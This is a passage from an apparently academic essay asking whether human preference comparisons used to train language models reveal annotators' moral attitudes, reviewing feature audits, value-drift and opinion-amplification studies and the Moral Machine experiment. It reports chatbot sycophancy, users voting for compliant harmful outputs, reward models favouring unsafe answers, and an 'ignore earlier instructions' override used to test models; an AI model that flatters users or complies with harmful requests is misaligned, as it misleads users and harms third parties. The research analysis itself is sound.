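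The audit still usefully describes what the conversations are about. Duty, civility and justice together account for about 20% of the hand-labelled texts. Moral questions are most likely to be explicit in these conversations, though an annotator could also object morally to careless medical advice in a conversation labelled information seeking. Obi and colleagues worry that a dataset with so few conversations about justice cannot cover the subject's variety. That worry is reasonable, but a larger share of such conversations would not show that annotators had chosen on grounds of justice.

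### Agreement with the user

To find out why one response was preferred, a researcher has to compare it with the other. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) did this in an influential early paper, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which studied chatbots' habit of telling users what they want to hear. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and asked GPT-4 to compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or less assertive. Each feature got +1 if the first response had more of it, −1 if the second did, and 0 if there was no difference.

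They then fitted a weight to each feature so that the weighted sum predicted the annotators' choices. This is the same kind of model as the earlier one with separate weights for taste and kindness, but it has 23 weights instead of two, and GPT-4 supplied the scores. They also assumed that each weight was probably close to zero, so a feature needed evidence to get a large weight.

Sharma and colleagues' model used 23 features that can each be described in a few words, and it predicted 71.3% of choices it had not been trained on. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same dataset, reached about 72%, but its predictions can't be explained in such simple terms. A single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by at most about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness made a response more likely to be preferred, as did matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences.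 When the researchers varied the analysis, matching the user was always among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive.

An annotator may prefer responses that agree with her simply because she enjoys agreement, which is a liking. She may also have moral reasons. If she tells the chatbot that factory farming is wrong and one response defends it, she may reject that response because she disapproves of factory farming. The agreement feature covers this case, plain flattery, and agreement about which film is best, so we cannot infer from its weight how often each occurs.

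### Letting the data supply the features

Sharma and colleagues could only find features they had thought of in advance. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, avoid this by extracting the features from the pairs themselves. They proceed as follows:

1. They convert each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content, and subtract one response's list from the other's. The result represents how the two responses differ.
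2. They train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small neural network that has to rebuild each list of differences from a few features out of a fixed set, here about four out of 32. Because it can use so few at a time, each feature tends to correspond to one recognisable way in which responses differ. A feature's sign shows which response has more of it.
3. They show a language model five pairs on which a feature is strong and ask it to describe the difference, for example as "uses emojis". A second model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if these judgements correlate reliably with the feature's values.
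4. They fit a logistic regression, which estimates how much the feature raises or lowers the probability that a response wins. They control for the difference in word count, because many annotators prefer longer answers.

The first three steps don't use the choices. They identify what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the differences on which a dataset could record a preference. For example, if both responses in every pair refuse the request, the choices can't show whether annotators like refusals. The last step identifies expressed preferences, the differences that predict the choices.

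Movva and colleagues report each effect as a change in win rate. On LMArena, a public website where users compare two chatbots and vote for one, the change for refusing a request is −31%. This means a response is 31 percentage points less likely to win when only it refuses than when only the other response refuses. The effect is large, but if the two probabilities are evenly spaced around 50%, a refusal still wins about 34.5% of these votes.

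The researchers applied the method to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. The last column of the table lists features that a moral attitude could explain, whether or not it does.

| Dataset | Whose choices | Largest effects on win rate (points) | Features that could be moral |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Visitors to the website | Refuses the request −31; cautious, noncommittal framing −21; headings, lists and bold type +19 | Refuses the request −31; avoids sexual content −14 |
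| Community Alignment | Recruited annotators | Prose instead of lists −48; practical suggestions without ethical or social critique +36; unstructured prose −35 | Emphasises sustainability −34; traditional choices that respect authority +17 |
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Neutral, non-profane tone +14; no harmful advice +14; uncertain or evasive −14; goes along with violent or illegal requests −14 | All of these except evasiveness |
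| PRISM | Recruited annotators | Informative answer instead of a refusal or brief reply +44; answers only "yes" −32; says little of substance on Israel and Palestine −18 | Avoids moral and political judgements +8 |
| Reddit | Votes on people's comments | Concise, direct advice +31; long explanation or anecdote +29; brief reply without substance −12 | Curt, dismissive quip −3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Annotators, with several criteria merged into one choice | Fulfils a harmful request −34; explains how to get away with wrongdoing −30; brief reply without explanation −28 | Fulfils a harmful request −34; explains how to get away with wrongdoing −30 |
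| Tulu 3 | A mixture of datasets | Fluent language +43; answers the prompt directly +41; very short reply −34 | Fulfils a request that breaks content rules +10 |

In five of the seven datasets, most of the largest effects concern style or how well the response fulfills the request. Annotators like lists and direct answers, and they dislike replies that say too little. The exceptions are HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which contain many harmful requests because their developers wanted to train safer models.

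The two large positive effects for Reddit, for concise advice and for long explanations, look contradictory. Movva and colleagues estimated each feature's effect separately, and they warn that the short phrases they use to describe features rarely capture them completely. Averaged over the seven datasets, the correlation between a description and its feature was only 0.33. A description such as "refuses the request" is therefore a starting point for reading the pairs, as Movva and colleagues recommend, and not an exact measurement.

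### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues compared their features with a reward model trained on the same choices. They measured both by AUC, the probability that a model scores a pair in which the first response won higher than a pair in which the second won. Guessing gives 0.5. Across five datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. On average, the features captured 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

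The listed features captured 93% of what a reward model learns from LMArena and 77% from PRISM, but only 30% from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Moral considerations could be part of what is missing there. One reason for the gap may be that the method compares the two responses without looking at the prompt. The same paragraph about locks could be ordinary advice to a user shut out of his own house or help with a burglary. Adding information about how the responses relate to the prompt barely improved prediction on average, but on HH-RLHF it raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674. Some annotators there may have judged what the chatbot did in response to a request as well as the text itself, but the gain could also come from correctness and relevance, which depend on the prompt too.

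The researchers had some evidence that the features match people's own reasons. Some annotators for Community Alignment had explained in writing why they preferred a response. A language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with the four features that were active in each pair, and 60.4% matched at least one, against 33.3% for four random inactive features. In the printed examples, one annotator says that a list made a cycling route easier to follow, and another praises practical tips for booking a flight. Sen thought we need statements like these in addition to choices. But a match means only that the annotator mentioned the same subject as the feature, and the researchers instructed the model to ignore whether she liked or disliked it.

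### Other automatic lists

To extract features, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, showed GPT-4o one text alongside five others and asked what was distinctive about it. They removed duplicates and any feature that appeared in fewer than 5% of the texts, then selected the features that best helped a smaller language model reproduce the originals. They did this with 1,000 preferred responses from HH-RLHF and 1,000 from the Reddit data, and got 50 features for each. Another model then rated responses on each feature from 1 to 10, and the researchers used the ratings to predict people's choices.

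The predictions were right 68.1% of the time on Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 67.9% on Reddit, compared with 68.9% and 65.9% for predictions from fourteen features that experts wrote by hand. On HH-RLHF, the features with the largest positive weights were educational content (0.283), clear sections (0.206), detailed explanations and examples (0.197) and polite acknowledgement (0.187). On Reddit, they were surprise (0.217), length and detail (0.170) and a playful, whimsical tone (0.159). None of the features with the ten largest weights in either dataset is clearly moral.

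Morality may still have played a part, because the procedure could easily miss it. Bravansky and colleagues chose the features that help to reproduce the winning responses, not the ones that separate winners from losers. The 5% threshold would also exclude a consideration as rare as justice and rights was in the hand-labelled sample. One of the 50 features for HH-RLHF is "uses a direct refusal", but its rating scale runs from an indirect or polite refusal to a blunt or harsh one, so it measures how the chatbot refused more than whether it did. An annotator who thinks it right to refuse the cruel joke could rate a gentle refusal 1 on this scale and still pick it.

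*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) presents a method for compressing a preference dataset into a short list of principles. The name refers to Constitutional AI, in which developers write principles and a model applies them. Findeis et al. instead infer principles from choices. They ask a language model to propose principles that would explain the choices in individual pairs. Then they group similar proposals and rank them by testing them on the data. They suggest that such lists could reveal undesirable biases among annotators.

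Movva and colleagues ran this method on five datasets and compared its ten leading principles for each with the ten leading features from their own method. Of the 50 features, 43 were statistically significant predictors of choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. On PKU-SafeRLHF, each method had 8 significant predictors out of 10, and the principles did better when the researchers put both sets into one regression. On LMArena, the principles included one about creativity and clarity, but none about unsafe answers or formatting. An independent comparison would be more convincing, since Movva and colleagues designed one of the two methods.

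The word "principle" could also mislead. A principle in Hare's sense is something a person accepts and is prepared to apply to herself. The principles on these lists are generalisations that fit many people's clicks. "Directly answers the user's question with specifics" can fit all those clicks without anyone having adopted it, and "refuses to demean people" could be on a list because the annotators' instructions required it.

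*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model with a built-in sparse autoencoder, whose features GPT-4o labelled from the texts that activated them. One feature associated with preferred texts concerns privacy, respect and responsible communication, which GPT-4o described as ethical considerations. This shows that the reward model responds to ethical subject matter, but annotators may have preferred those texts for other reasons. For example, a text may discuss privacy at length because the user asked about it, and an annotator may prefer it because it is thorough.

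### Reddit users and hired annotators

Movva and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on each dataset, so the features are not directly comparable across datasets. To compare preferences, they selected 12 general features and, for 10,000 pairs per dataset, asked a language model which response had more of each feature.

Several preferences reversed from one dataset to another. A flippant joke in place of substantive advice made a response more likely to win on Reddit and LMArena but less likely to win in HH-RLHF. LMArena's users strongly preferred an informal, expressive tone, but that tone had the largest negative effect of any feature in PRISM. Reddit users favoured responses that took a critical stance and emphasised harms, but Community Alignment's annotators did not.

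Reddit users and hired annotators were judging different things, so their opposite preferences do not show that they disagree about how people should talk. Reddit users voted on comments that other people had written for an audience. The researchers also kept only pairs in which the winning comment had at least ten votes and twice as many as the other, so the data reflect what pleased a crowd. The annotators judged how a chatbot should answer one person. Someone could enjoy a joke in a Reddit thread and dislike the same joke from a chatbot she had asked for help, as we would expect if her preferences were matters of taste. But moral judgements may also depend on the setting, if the joke is at the expense of a person in distress. We therefore cannot tell from the reversal which kind of attitude is behind it.

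Movva and colleagues point out that developers often combine several datasets to train one model, and that the combined data may contain contradictory preferences. Standard training does not represent the disagreement, so the preferences may cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways.

### Features that could be moral

Some features in these audits are plainly stylistic. People don't ordinarily think less of a stranger for preferring paragraphs to bullet points. Other features concern the value a response expresses, the help it gives a wrongdoer, or how it addresses or describes people. Moral attitudes could explain choices about these features, but there are other possible explanations.

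In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. From the pairs, Movva and colleagues concluded that the annotators were probably rejecting advice they had not asked for, rather than showing indifference to the environment. 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically in the centre or on the left. One user had asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response told her that sustainability should come first in fashion, even for formal events, and suggested renting or buying second-hand. Another user wanted help building a website and got advice about renewable energy. In a different conversation, one annotator explained her choice by mentioning that a restaurant in Barcelona used local, sustainable ingredients.

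Relevance may not fully explain the effect, because the size of the effect varied with annotators' politics (p = 3.3 × 10⁻⁷). Some annotators may have disliked environmental advice itself, and others may have found it presumptuous for a chatbot to bring up ethics unprompted. Either way, a vote against a response that mentions a value does not show that the annotator rejects the value.

Tone raises the same difficulty. Annotators for HH-RLHF preferred a neutral, non-profane tone by 14 points. An annotator may reject a response because she thinks its insults are wrong, or because she dislikes swearing even when it insults nobody. The tone feature does not separate insults from other profanity.

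Looking for moral language in the responses doesn't help identify annotators' moral attitudes either. In HH-RLHF, responses that avoided expressing emotions or moral judgements were about 5 points less likely to win, while in PRISM, responses that avoided moral and political judgements were about 8 points more likely to win. These effects describe whether annotators like a chatbot to moralise, and they may like or dislike that whether or not they hold firm moral views themselves.

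Moral attitudes are most likely to show up in choices about harmful requests. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a response that fulfilled a harmful request was 34 points less likely to win than one that refused. In HH-RLHF, a response that went along with a violent or illegal request was 14 points less likely to win, which means it still won about 43% of the time if the win rates are evenly spaced around 50%. Disapproval of helping wrongdoers would explain the direction of both effects, but so would compliance with the developers' aims, since they collected both datasets partly to make models harmless. The HH-RLHF workers could interpret "harmless" for themselves, so their choices are somewhat better evidence of their own attitudes, though a worker can judge a response harmful without disapproving of it.

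### What a vote against a refusal means

Movva and colleagues found the opposite preference on LMArena. They read the pairs on which the refusal feature was strongest and found that users had almost always chosen a response that complied over one that declined, even when the compliant response was toxic, sexual or harmful. Movva and colleagues call such preferences unsafe and the votes misaligned.

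Some of their examples are less clear-cut than these words suggest. One user asked for an interview with the only survivor of a plane crash, who had no food and whose companions had mysteriously disappeared. The winning response hinted that she had eaten them, and the losing response declined because the request implied harmful acts. People can enjoy a macabre story without approving of cannibalism, just as they can prefer the better speech for the villain of a play. Other examples are sexual, and some would disturb most readers much more.

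A user on the site might ask for the cruel joke about a colleague and vote against the chatbot that declines. Her vote could be a simple liking, since she wanted to laugh and got a refusal. Unlike most hired annotators, she has a stake in the request. Like the mere wish of Hare's creditor to see his debtor in prison, her vote commits her to nothing about requests for jokes about herself.

But she may also think it wrong for a company's product to control what an adult can read or write. That is a moral attitude if she would also object when other people's requests are refused, including some whose results she would dislike. Some people hold views like this. Obi and colleagues mention users who complain that chatbots censor them and favour other people's values over theirs.

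The website asks her to compare two chatbots, and she may instead take this to mean which of them did what she asked. Her vote against a chatbot that declined would then express neither a taste nor a moral view about refusing. In Hausman's terms it would be a partial evaluation. Some users may submit a shocking request just to see what the chatbots will do, and vote for the one that surprises them.

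The audit contains weak evidence about which explanation is more common. If users mainly objected to being lectured, we would expect responses with ethical reasoning to lose many votes. On LMArena, giving detailed explanations and ethical reasoning instead of a minimal reply lowered the win rate by only 2 points. But many of the pairs with that feature may not involve refusals, so the small drop is only slight evidence against the idea that votes express a principled objection to lecturing.

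Movva and colleagues also found that users disfavoured responses that avoided sexual content, by 14 points. To test whether this was just a dislike of refusals, they removed every pair in which either response explicitly refused (8.8% of the data), and the effect did not change. Some users therefore seem to have wanted the content itself, which supports the explanation that they were expressing likings. But a response that leaves out the sexual part of a request without saying so also fails to do what the user asked, so the result also fits a judgement about how well the response did the task. Another feature, producing explicit content instead of refusing, raised the win rate by only 1 point, which is puzzling. Either that feature is poorly described or users want such content less than the 14-point effect suggests.

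Liking and judgements about the task seem more likely than moral objection to explain most of these votes, because users chose the requests themselves and wanted them fulfilled. To test this, a researcher could show users refusals of other people's requests and ask whether the chatbot was wrong to refuse. Users who object on principle should object to these refusals too, while users who only wanted their own requests fulfilled would have no reason to.

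### Reversing the votes

Movva and colleagues used the refusal feature to correct the data. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on up to 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the result. They tested the model on RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25%. When trained on the original data, the model got 8.9% of the safety questions right, so it systematically favoured unsafe answers. With 1,000 pairs reversed, it got 46.2% right, and its performance on the other parts of the benchmark, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

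The reversal also affected chatbot rankings. LMArena turns votes into scores using Elo, a rating system from chess. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the scores with the reversed votes, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

These results show that a small number of identifiable votes had a large influence, but not that the votes were mistakes. If a user's vote records that she liked a response, swapping the labels makes the record false. The researchers were replacing the users' preferences with their own judgement of what a chatbot should do, which Coyne would call extension of the designers' judgement. There is a good case for doing this when a user requests something dangerous, but it rests on the researchers' view of what is harmful, which cannot be derived from the votes.

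### Weights for each annotator

Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could tell whether annotators were divided over a feature by estimating how much its weight varied between them. They call a feature subjective if its weight varies a lot.

The most subjective feature by far was the use of prose instead of lists. Its average weight was −0.37, the lowest in the dataset, with a standard deviation between annotators of 0.42. From these figures, Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer prose, although the pooled data show a strong preference for lists. The next most subjective feature, with a standard deviation of 0.22, was whether a drafted text came as prose or as an outline. Emphasis on sustainability had the same standard deviation and an average weight of −0.28. By the same kind of calculation, about 10% of annotators favoured it.

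The researchers then fitted a general model to the choices of annotators who had contributed few comparisons. For each of the more active annotators, they adjusted only the weight for prose against lists, using up to 16 of her conversations. This raised the AUC on her remaining choices by up to 1.1 percentage points, a small but statistically significant gain. Fewer conversations were enough when the researchers picked those in which the two responses differed most in layout.

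Movva and colleagues deliberately adjusted only this weight. They think a chatbot can safely adapt to a user's taste in layout, but that adapting to her politics could put her in an echo chamber. Their distinction resembles the one expressivists draw between liking and moral approval, but it doesn't come from the weights. Annotators vary as much on sustainability as on the layout of drafted texts, so the amount of disagreement can't show which is a matter of taste, and the researchers had to decide that themselves.

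## What training on comparisons does to the values a model expresses

If people's choices between answers reflect their moral attitudes, training a language model on those choices should change the moral views it expresses. For example, if annotators keep picking responses that oppose the death penalty, the trained model's responses should oppose it more often. In *Value Drifts* (2025; journal version 2026), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues looked for such changes at each stage of training.

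### Measuring a model's stance

Bhatia and colleagues started with four base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. They first trained each model on questions paired with good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The training data was either WildChat, which contains real conversations between users and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, which contains instructions and answers written by another OpenAI model.

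They then trained these models with three algorithms on comparisons from HH-RLHF and from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI system rated the responses. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses a reward model and the usual penalty for moving far from the starting model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and SimPO need no reward model, and SimPO has little further effect once the chosen response is ahead of the rejected one by a set margin.

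For the test, the researchers drew 550 questions from PRISM, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. They left out factual questions, such as what the current immigration rate is. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and found 92% agreement. If a model's average probability of supporting immigration rises from 0.20 to 0.35 during a stage of training, the drift is +0.15.

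### Ordinary comparisons

The models' stances changed most during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Fine-tuning on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first 9% of training steps. Fine-tuning on Alpaca instead raised its probability of supporting immigration by 0.15. These changes match the training data, since 72.3% of the WildChat conversations on the test topics were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat conversations, 62% were refusals and the rest were balanced answers.

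Training on comparisons afterwards had much less effect. Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift as minimal, which is a little too strong for UltraFeedback, where support for climate action rose by 0.27 under SimPO and 0.20 under PPO. The models mostly became less neutral and more supportive, possibly because UltraFeedback's ratings reward helpfulness and following instructions. A refusal scores badly on both, so the ratings could have made the models less neutral without favouring either side of any debate.

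Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to a low value gap, meaning that the chosen and rejected responses express nearly the same values. To measure the gap, they took the pairs closest in subject to their test questions and compared the stances of the two responses. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.8 of being supportive and 0.2 of being neutral, and the rejected one has 0.7 and 0.3, the distance between them is about 0.14. Two responses that certainly take opposite sides are about 1.41 apart. In both datasets, the distance was very small for most pairs. The researchers concluded, in line with the feature audits, that most pairs differ mainly in length, tone and style. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes a similar explanation, that prompts whose responses are alike give DPO only a weak signal to learn from.

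The measure covers only part of what annotators might care about. A cruel joke about a colleague and a polite refusal to write it are both neutral on abortion, immigration and the death penalty, so their distance would be close to zero. An annotator could still have picked the refusal because she disapproved of the joke. The low value gap is good evidence that most pairs do not contrast opposing opinions on public issues, but weaker evidence that they lack moral contrast, especially since reversing a thousand votes about refusals changed how a reward model judged unsafe answers.

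The UltraFeedback result is also not direct evidence about human attitudes, because no human made the choices. Only the HH-RLHF result reflects the effect of human choices.

Another possibility is that the models already expressed the values that the comparisons favoured. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 on human feedback before it produced the answers in WildChat. If annotators had taught GPT-3.5 to be neutral about abortion, SFT on its answers would pass that neutrality on, and further comparisons that favoured neutrality would change little. We should then expect only a small drift, even from data full of annotators' attitudes.

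### Pairs built to disagree

To test their explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built comparisons with a large value gap. They had a Qwen model write two responses to each of 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, one supporting a value and one opposing it. When asked how to handle violent criminals, for example, the model described the death penalty as just and necessary in one response and as irreversible in the other. The researchers then made two versions of the dataset, labelling the supporting response "chosen" in one and the opposing response "chosen" in the other.

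The table gives results for the smallest Llama model after SFT on WildChat. The UltraFeedback column appears to come from the same model.

| Topic | Algorithm | UltraFeedback: change in support | Built pairs, supporting response chosen: change in support | Built pairs, opposing response chosen: change in opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | PPO | +0.05 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Abortion | DPO | +0.07 | +0.84 | +0.90 |
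| Abortion | SimPO | +0.11 | +0.43 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | PPO | +0.11 | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| Immigration | DPO | +0.02 | +0.53 | +0.46 |
| Immigration | SimPO | +0.18 | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| Climate action | PPO | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| Climate action | DPO | +0.01 | +0.44 | +0.57 |
| Climate action | SimPO | +0.27 | +0.24 | +0.02 |

The DPO rows support the explanation very well. DPO hardly changed the model's support for abortion with ordinary pairs but changed its stance almost completely with the built ones. The PPO rows do not support the explanation, since the built pairs had even less effect on the model's support than UltraFeedback did. The SimPO results are mixed.

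Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for moving away from the starting point, and they found larger drifts when they weakened the penalty. Their settings may also contribute, because the recommended values they followed gave DPO a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. But PPO raised opposition by as much as 0.54 in a model first trained on Alpaca and then on pairs favouring the opposing side. The paper prints identical drifts for the Llama and Qwen models in this setup, so at least one of those tables is probably wrong.

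The results for racism suggest a problem with the measure. When the chosen responses opposed racism, DPO raised the model's measured opposition to racism by 0.15 and its measured support by 0.18. GPT-4o judged whether an answer supported "the given topic of racism", and it may have classified some answers that took racism seriously as supporting it.

PPO hardly changed the values this model expressed, even with pairs that took opposite sides, so a small effect after PPO is poor evidence about what the pairs contain. A researcher who wants to learn about a dataset from its effects should first check that the algorithm can change a model's expressed values at the settings she uses.

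Ordinary datasets do contain some pairs with a clear value gap. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave. They searched six public datasets, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, for pairs in which one response was clearly closer to a value than the other. They found enough for 49 of the values, with 4,000 separate pairs each. DPO on these pairs consistently moved models towards the value in question. Most pairs in the datasets could still have a small value gap, because the datasets contain many more pairs than these. The researchers selected the pairs for the values in them, so the experiment does not show that annotators generally favoured those values.

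### Mixtures of opinion

When annotators disagree, their attitudes may cancel out. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested this by controlling the share of each opinion in the data. They used OpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, with the answers of different groups of Americans. They kept 460 questions on which the most common answers of two groups fell on opposite sides of the scale. Of these, 200 divided Democrats from Republicans, 156 divided people with more education from people with less, and 104 divided evangelical Protestants from everyone else.

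The researchers trained on 25 reworded versions of each question in one half of the question set and held back the other half for testing. Each comparison paired the two groups' answers. The researchers made 11 versions of the data, raising the share of examples that favoured the first group from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They then trained three base models (from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families) along five paths. Every path began with SFT, and some continued with DPO, GRPO (a reinforcement learning method that here rewarded the model for giving one group's answer), or both.

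A model's score is the share of its answers that match the first group, out of those that match either group. The effect is called amplification when this share is more lopsided than the data. If 70% of the examples favour Democrats and the model matches Democrats 85% of the time, the amplification is 15 points. The table shows the averages for the Llama model on the questions that divide Democrats from Republicans.

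| Training path | Questions covered in training | Questions held back |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +13.8 | −4.7 |
| SFT, then DPO | +17.9 | −2.0 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +11.4 | −5.5 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +0.2 | −10.5 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +17.3 | −4.1 |

On the covered questions, 44 of the 45 combinations of model, pair of groups and path showed some amplification. On the held-back questions, the models usually moved in the same direction as the data but by less. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their answers stayed close to the proportions in the data.

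These results are consistent with the finding in *Value Drifts* that comparisons can change a model's opinions when the two responses express different ones. DPO on a nearly neutral Llama model, with 60% of choices favouring the Democratic answer, produced a model that sided with Democrats 75% of the time. When 40% of choices favoured that answer, the resulting model sided with Democrats 24% of the time. A modest majority among annotators can therefore produce a much stronger lean in the model, so a model's stance is a poor guide to how many people favoured it.

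With a 50–50 mixture, the Llama model sided with Democrats 53% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show that every pair in the data contained two opposing opinions. The DPO models were fairly confident in their individual answers, averaging about 0.7 on a scale from 0 (all options equally likely) to 1 (certainty). So a model can look neutral overall by taking one group's side on some questions and the other group's on the rest. The same could happen with annotators who disagree about cruel jokes.

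Liu, Xu and colleagues also trained 11 Llama models to agree with Democrats at rates ranging from almost never to almost always, and then trained them again. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture brought all 11 back to the middle. DPO on a balanced mixture left them close to where they had started, and the most extreme models needed a clear majority of opposing opinions to reach the middle. This fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that SFT has the stronger influence on values, but here too the settings differed, with a learning rate 40 times higher for SFT than for DPO. After SFT, DPO and GRPO in turn, no mixture could bring 4 of the 11 models back to the middle.

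Two models with the same opinions could also differ in how easily they gave them up. The researchers tried five interventions:

- They told the model that most people, or most researchers, gave the opposing answer.
- They told it to ignore earlier instructions and give the opposing answer.
- They added a vector to its internal activations that pushed it towards the opposing group.
- They halved the changes that the last stage of training had made.
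- They trained it further on 40 examples of the opposing group's answers.

For Llama models trained in two stages, an instruction to ignore earlier instructions changed 58% of the relevant answers in models that were neutral after both stages, but only 2% in models that sided with Republicans after both. Halving the changes made in the last stage had almost no effect on models whose side had stayed the same, but it reversed 59% of the answers in models that had switched from Republican to Democratic. People with strong moral convictions also resist majorities, but the models' resistance depended on the order of their training, so it is not a sign that the people behind the data held their views as moral convictions.

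The study's pairs all contrast two opinions, and the researchers decided which answer to favour in each, so it does not test ordinary human comparisons. The questions cover subjects such as science, health and the economy, and many need not involve morality. On many questions the two groups' answers were distributed similarly, even though their most common answers differed.

### Values that come from elsewhere

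A reward model starts as a copy of a language model, so its scores depend on that model as well as on its training comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and used each model to score every word in its vocabulary as an answer. Gemma-based models gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", while Llama-based models gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills". Two models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, still differed in their top answers: one ranked versions of "Love" highest and the other "Freedom".

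Part of the difference was present before preference training. Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the probabilities that the base models gave to these words, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data. In an earlier analysis, the choice of base model accounted for about 27% of the variation in how differently reward models ranked words, so the data and the training method could explain much of the rest. Still, a reward model's high score for "Freedom" is not reliable evidence that its annotators valued freedom. One-word answers are also very different from the responses that annotators usually compare.

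*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) measures opinions in reward models by having them score each possible answer to a survey question. It turns the scores into percentages, using the same exponential formula that links scores to choices, so that they can be compared with real respondents' answers. The order of demographic groups, from best to worst represented, was fairly similar across reward models. Shared preference data could explain this, but so could similar pretraining text.

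Values can even spread between models through training data that contains no opinions. Liu, Xu and colleagues chose pairs of models that sided with opposite groups and had each answer 5,000 questions from tests of common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics. They then trained smaller models on those answers. In every case, the smaller model trained on answers from the first group's model agreed more with that group than the one trained on answers from the opposing model.

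### From a change in the model to an attitude in a person

Training on comparisons can change a model's stance on a moral issue even if no annotator has a moral attitude. In the experiment with built pairs, a Qwen model wrote both responses and the researchers labelled them by a fixed rule. Nobody approved or disapproved of either response, but DPO on these pairs raised the Llama model's support for abortion by 0.84.

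A change in one value may also be a side effect of training on another. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues measured how training a model towards one value changed its choices when it had to act on other values. The similarity of two values' written descriptions hardly predicted these side effects, with a rank correlation of 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match in order. Measurements from inside the models predicted them better, at 0.45. The researchers also cite a 2026 study in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. So if a model becomes more opposed to humiliating people after training on some comparisons, the annotators may have disapproved of humiliation, or they may have picked polite answers because they like politeness, and the model may have generalised from politeness to opposing humiliation.

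*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) describes training on 251,334 human moral judgements and, as a control, on the same data with the judgements shuffled among the actions within each area of morality. If a model changes as much with the shuffled judgements, the link between particular actions and people's judgements of them cannot be the cause of the change. A researcher could apply the same control to the cruel joke by swapping the chosen and rejected labels in a random half of the pairs and checking whether the model still became less willing to humiliate people.

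Even a clear difference from the shuffled version would not show why the annotators chose as they did. If most of them had picked refusals because they had heard the jokes before, the real labels would still favour refusals and the shuffled ones would not. The researcher could ask annotators whether their choice rested on their beliefs about right and wrong, then train one model on the choices of those who said yes and another on the choices of those who said no. If only the first model refused new cruel jokes that were much funnier than the old ones, the annotators' moral reasons would be a plausible explanation.

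## Comparisons and surveys designed to collect moral views

Researchers have also designed comparisons and surveys specifically to collect moral views. They have asked people whom a self-driving car should spare, which patient should get a kidney, and what a chatbot should consider when a girl asks it about an abortion. But people can answer a question on a moral subject by guessing or by siding with people like themselves, so the subject alone does not make the answer a moral judgement.

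### Whom a self-driving car should spare

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a website that showed visitors a self-driving car about to crash. The car could stay on course or swerve, and in either case someone would die. Visitors clicked on the outcome they found preferable. Over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million of these decisions, in sessions of 13 accidents. The website varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex and social status, whether they were crossing the road legally, and whether they were passengers or pedestrians.

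The researchers used conjoint analysis, which estimates how much each factor changes people's choices, averaged over the other factors. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than elderly ones. If the two probabilities add up to 100%, visitors spared the young about three times out of four. Weaker preferences included sparing executives over homeless people.

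Because the website varied the factors separately, researchers can estimate their weights much more easily than the weights of taste and kindness in ordinary chatbot data. But a weight for youth does not show why visitors favoured the young. One visitor may think a child has more life to lose, another may be thinking of her own daughter, and another may just find a dead child harder to picture.

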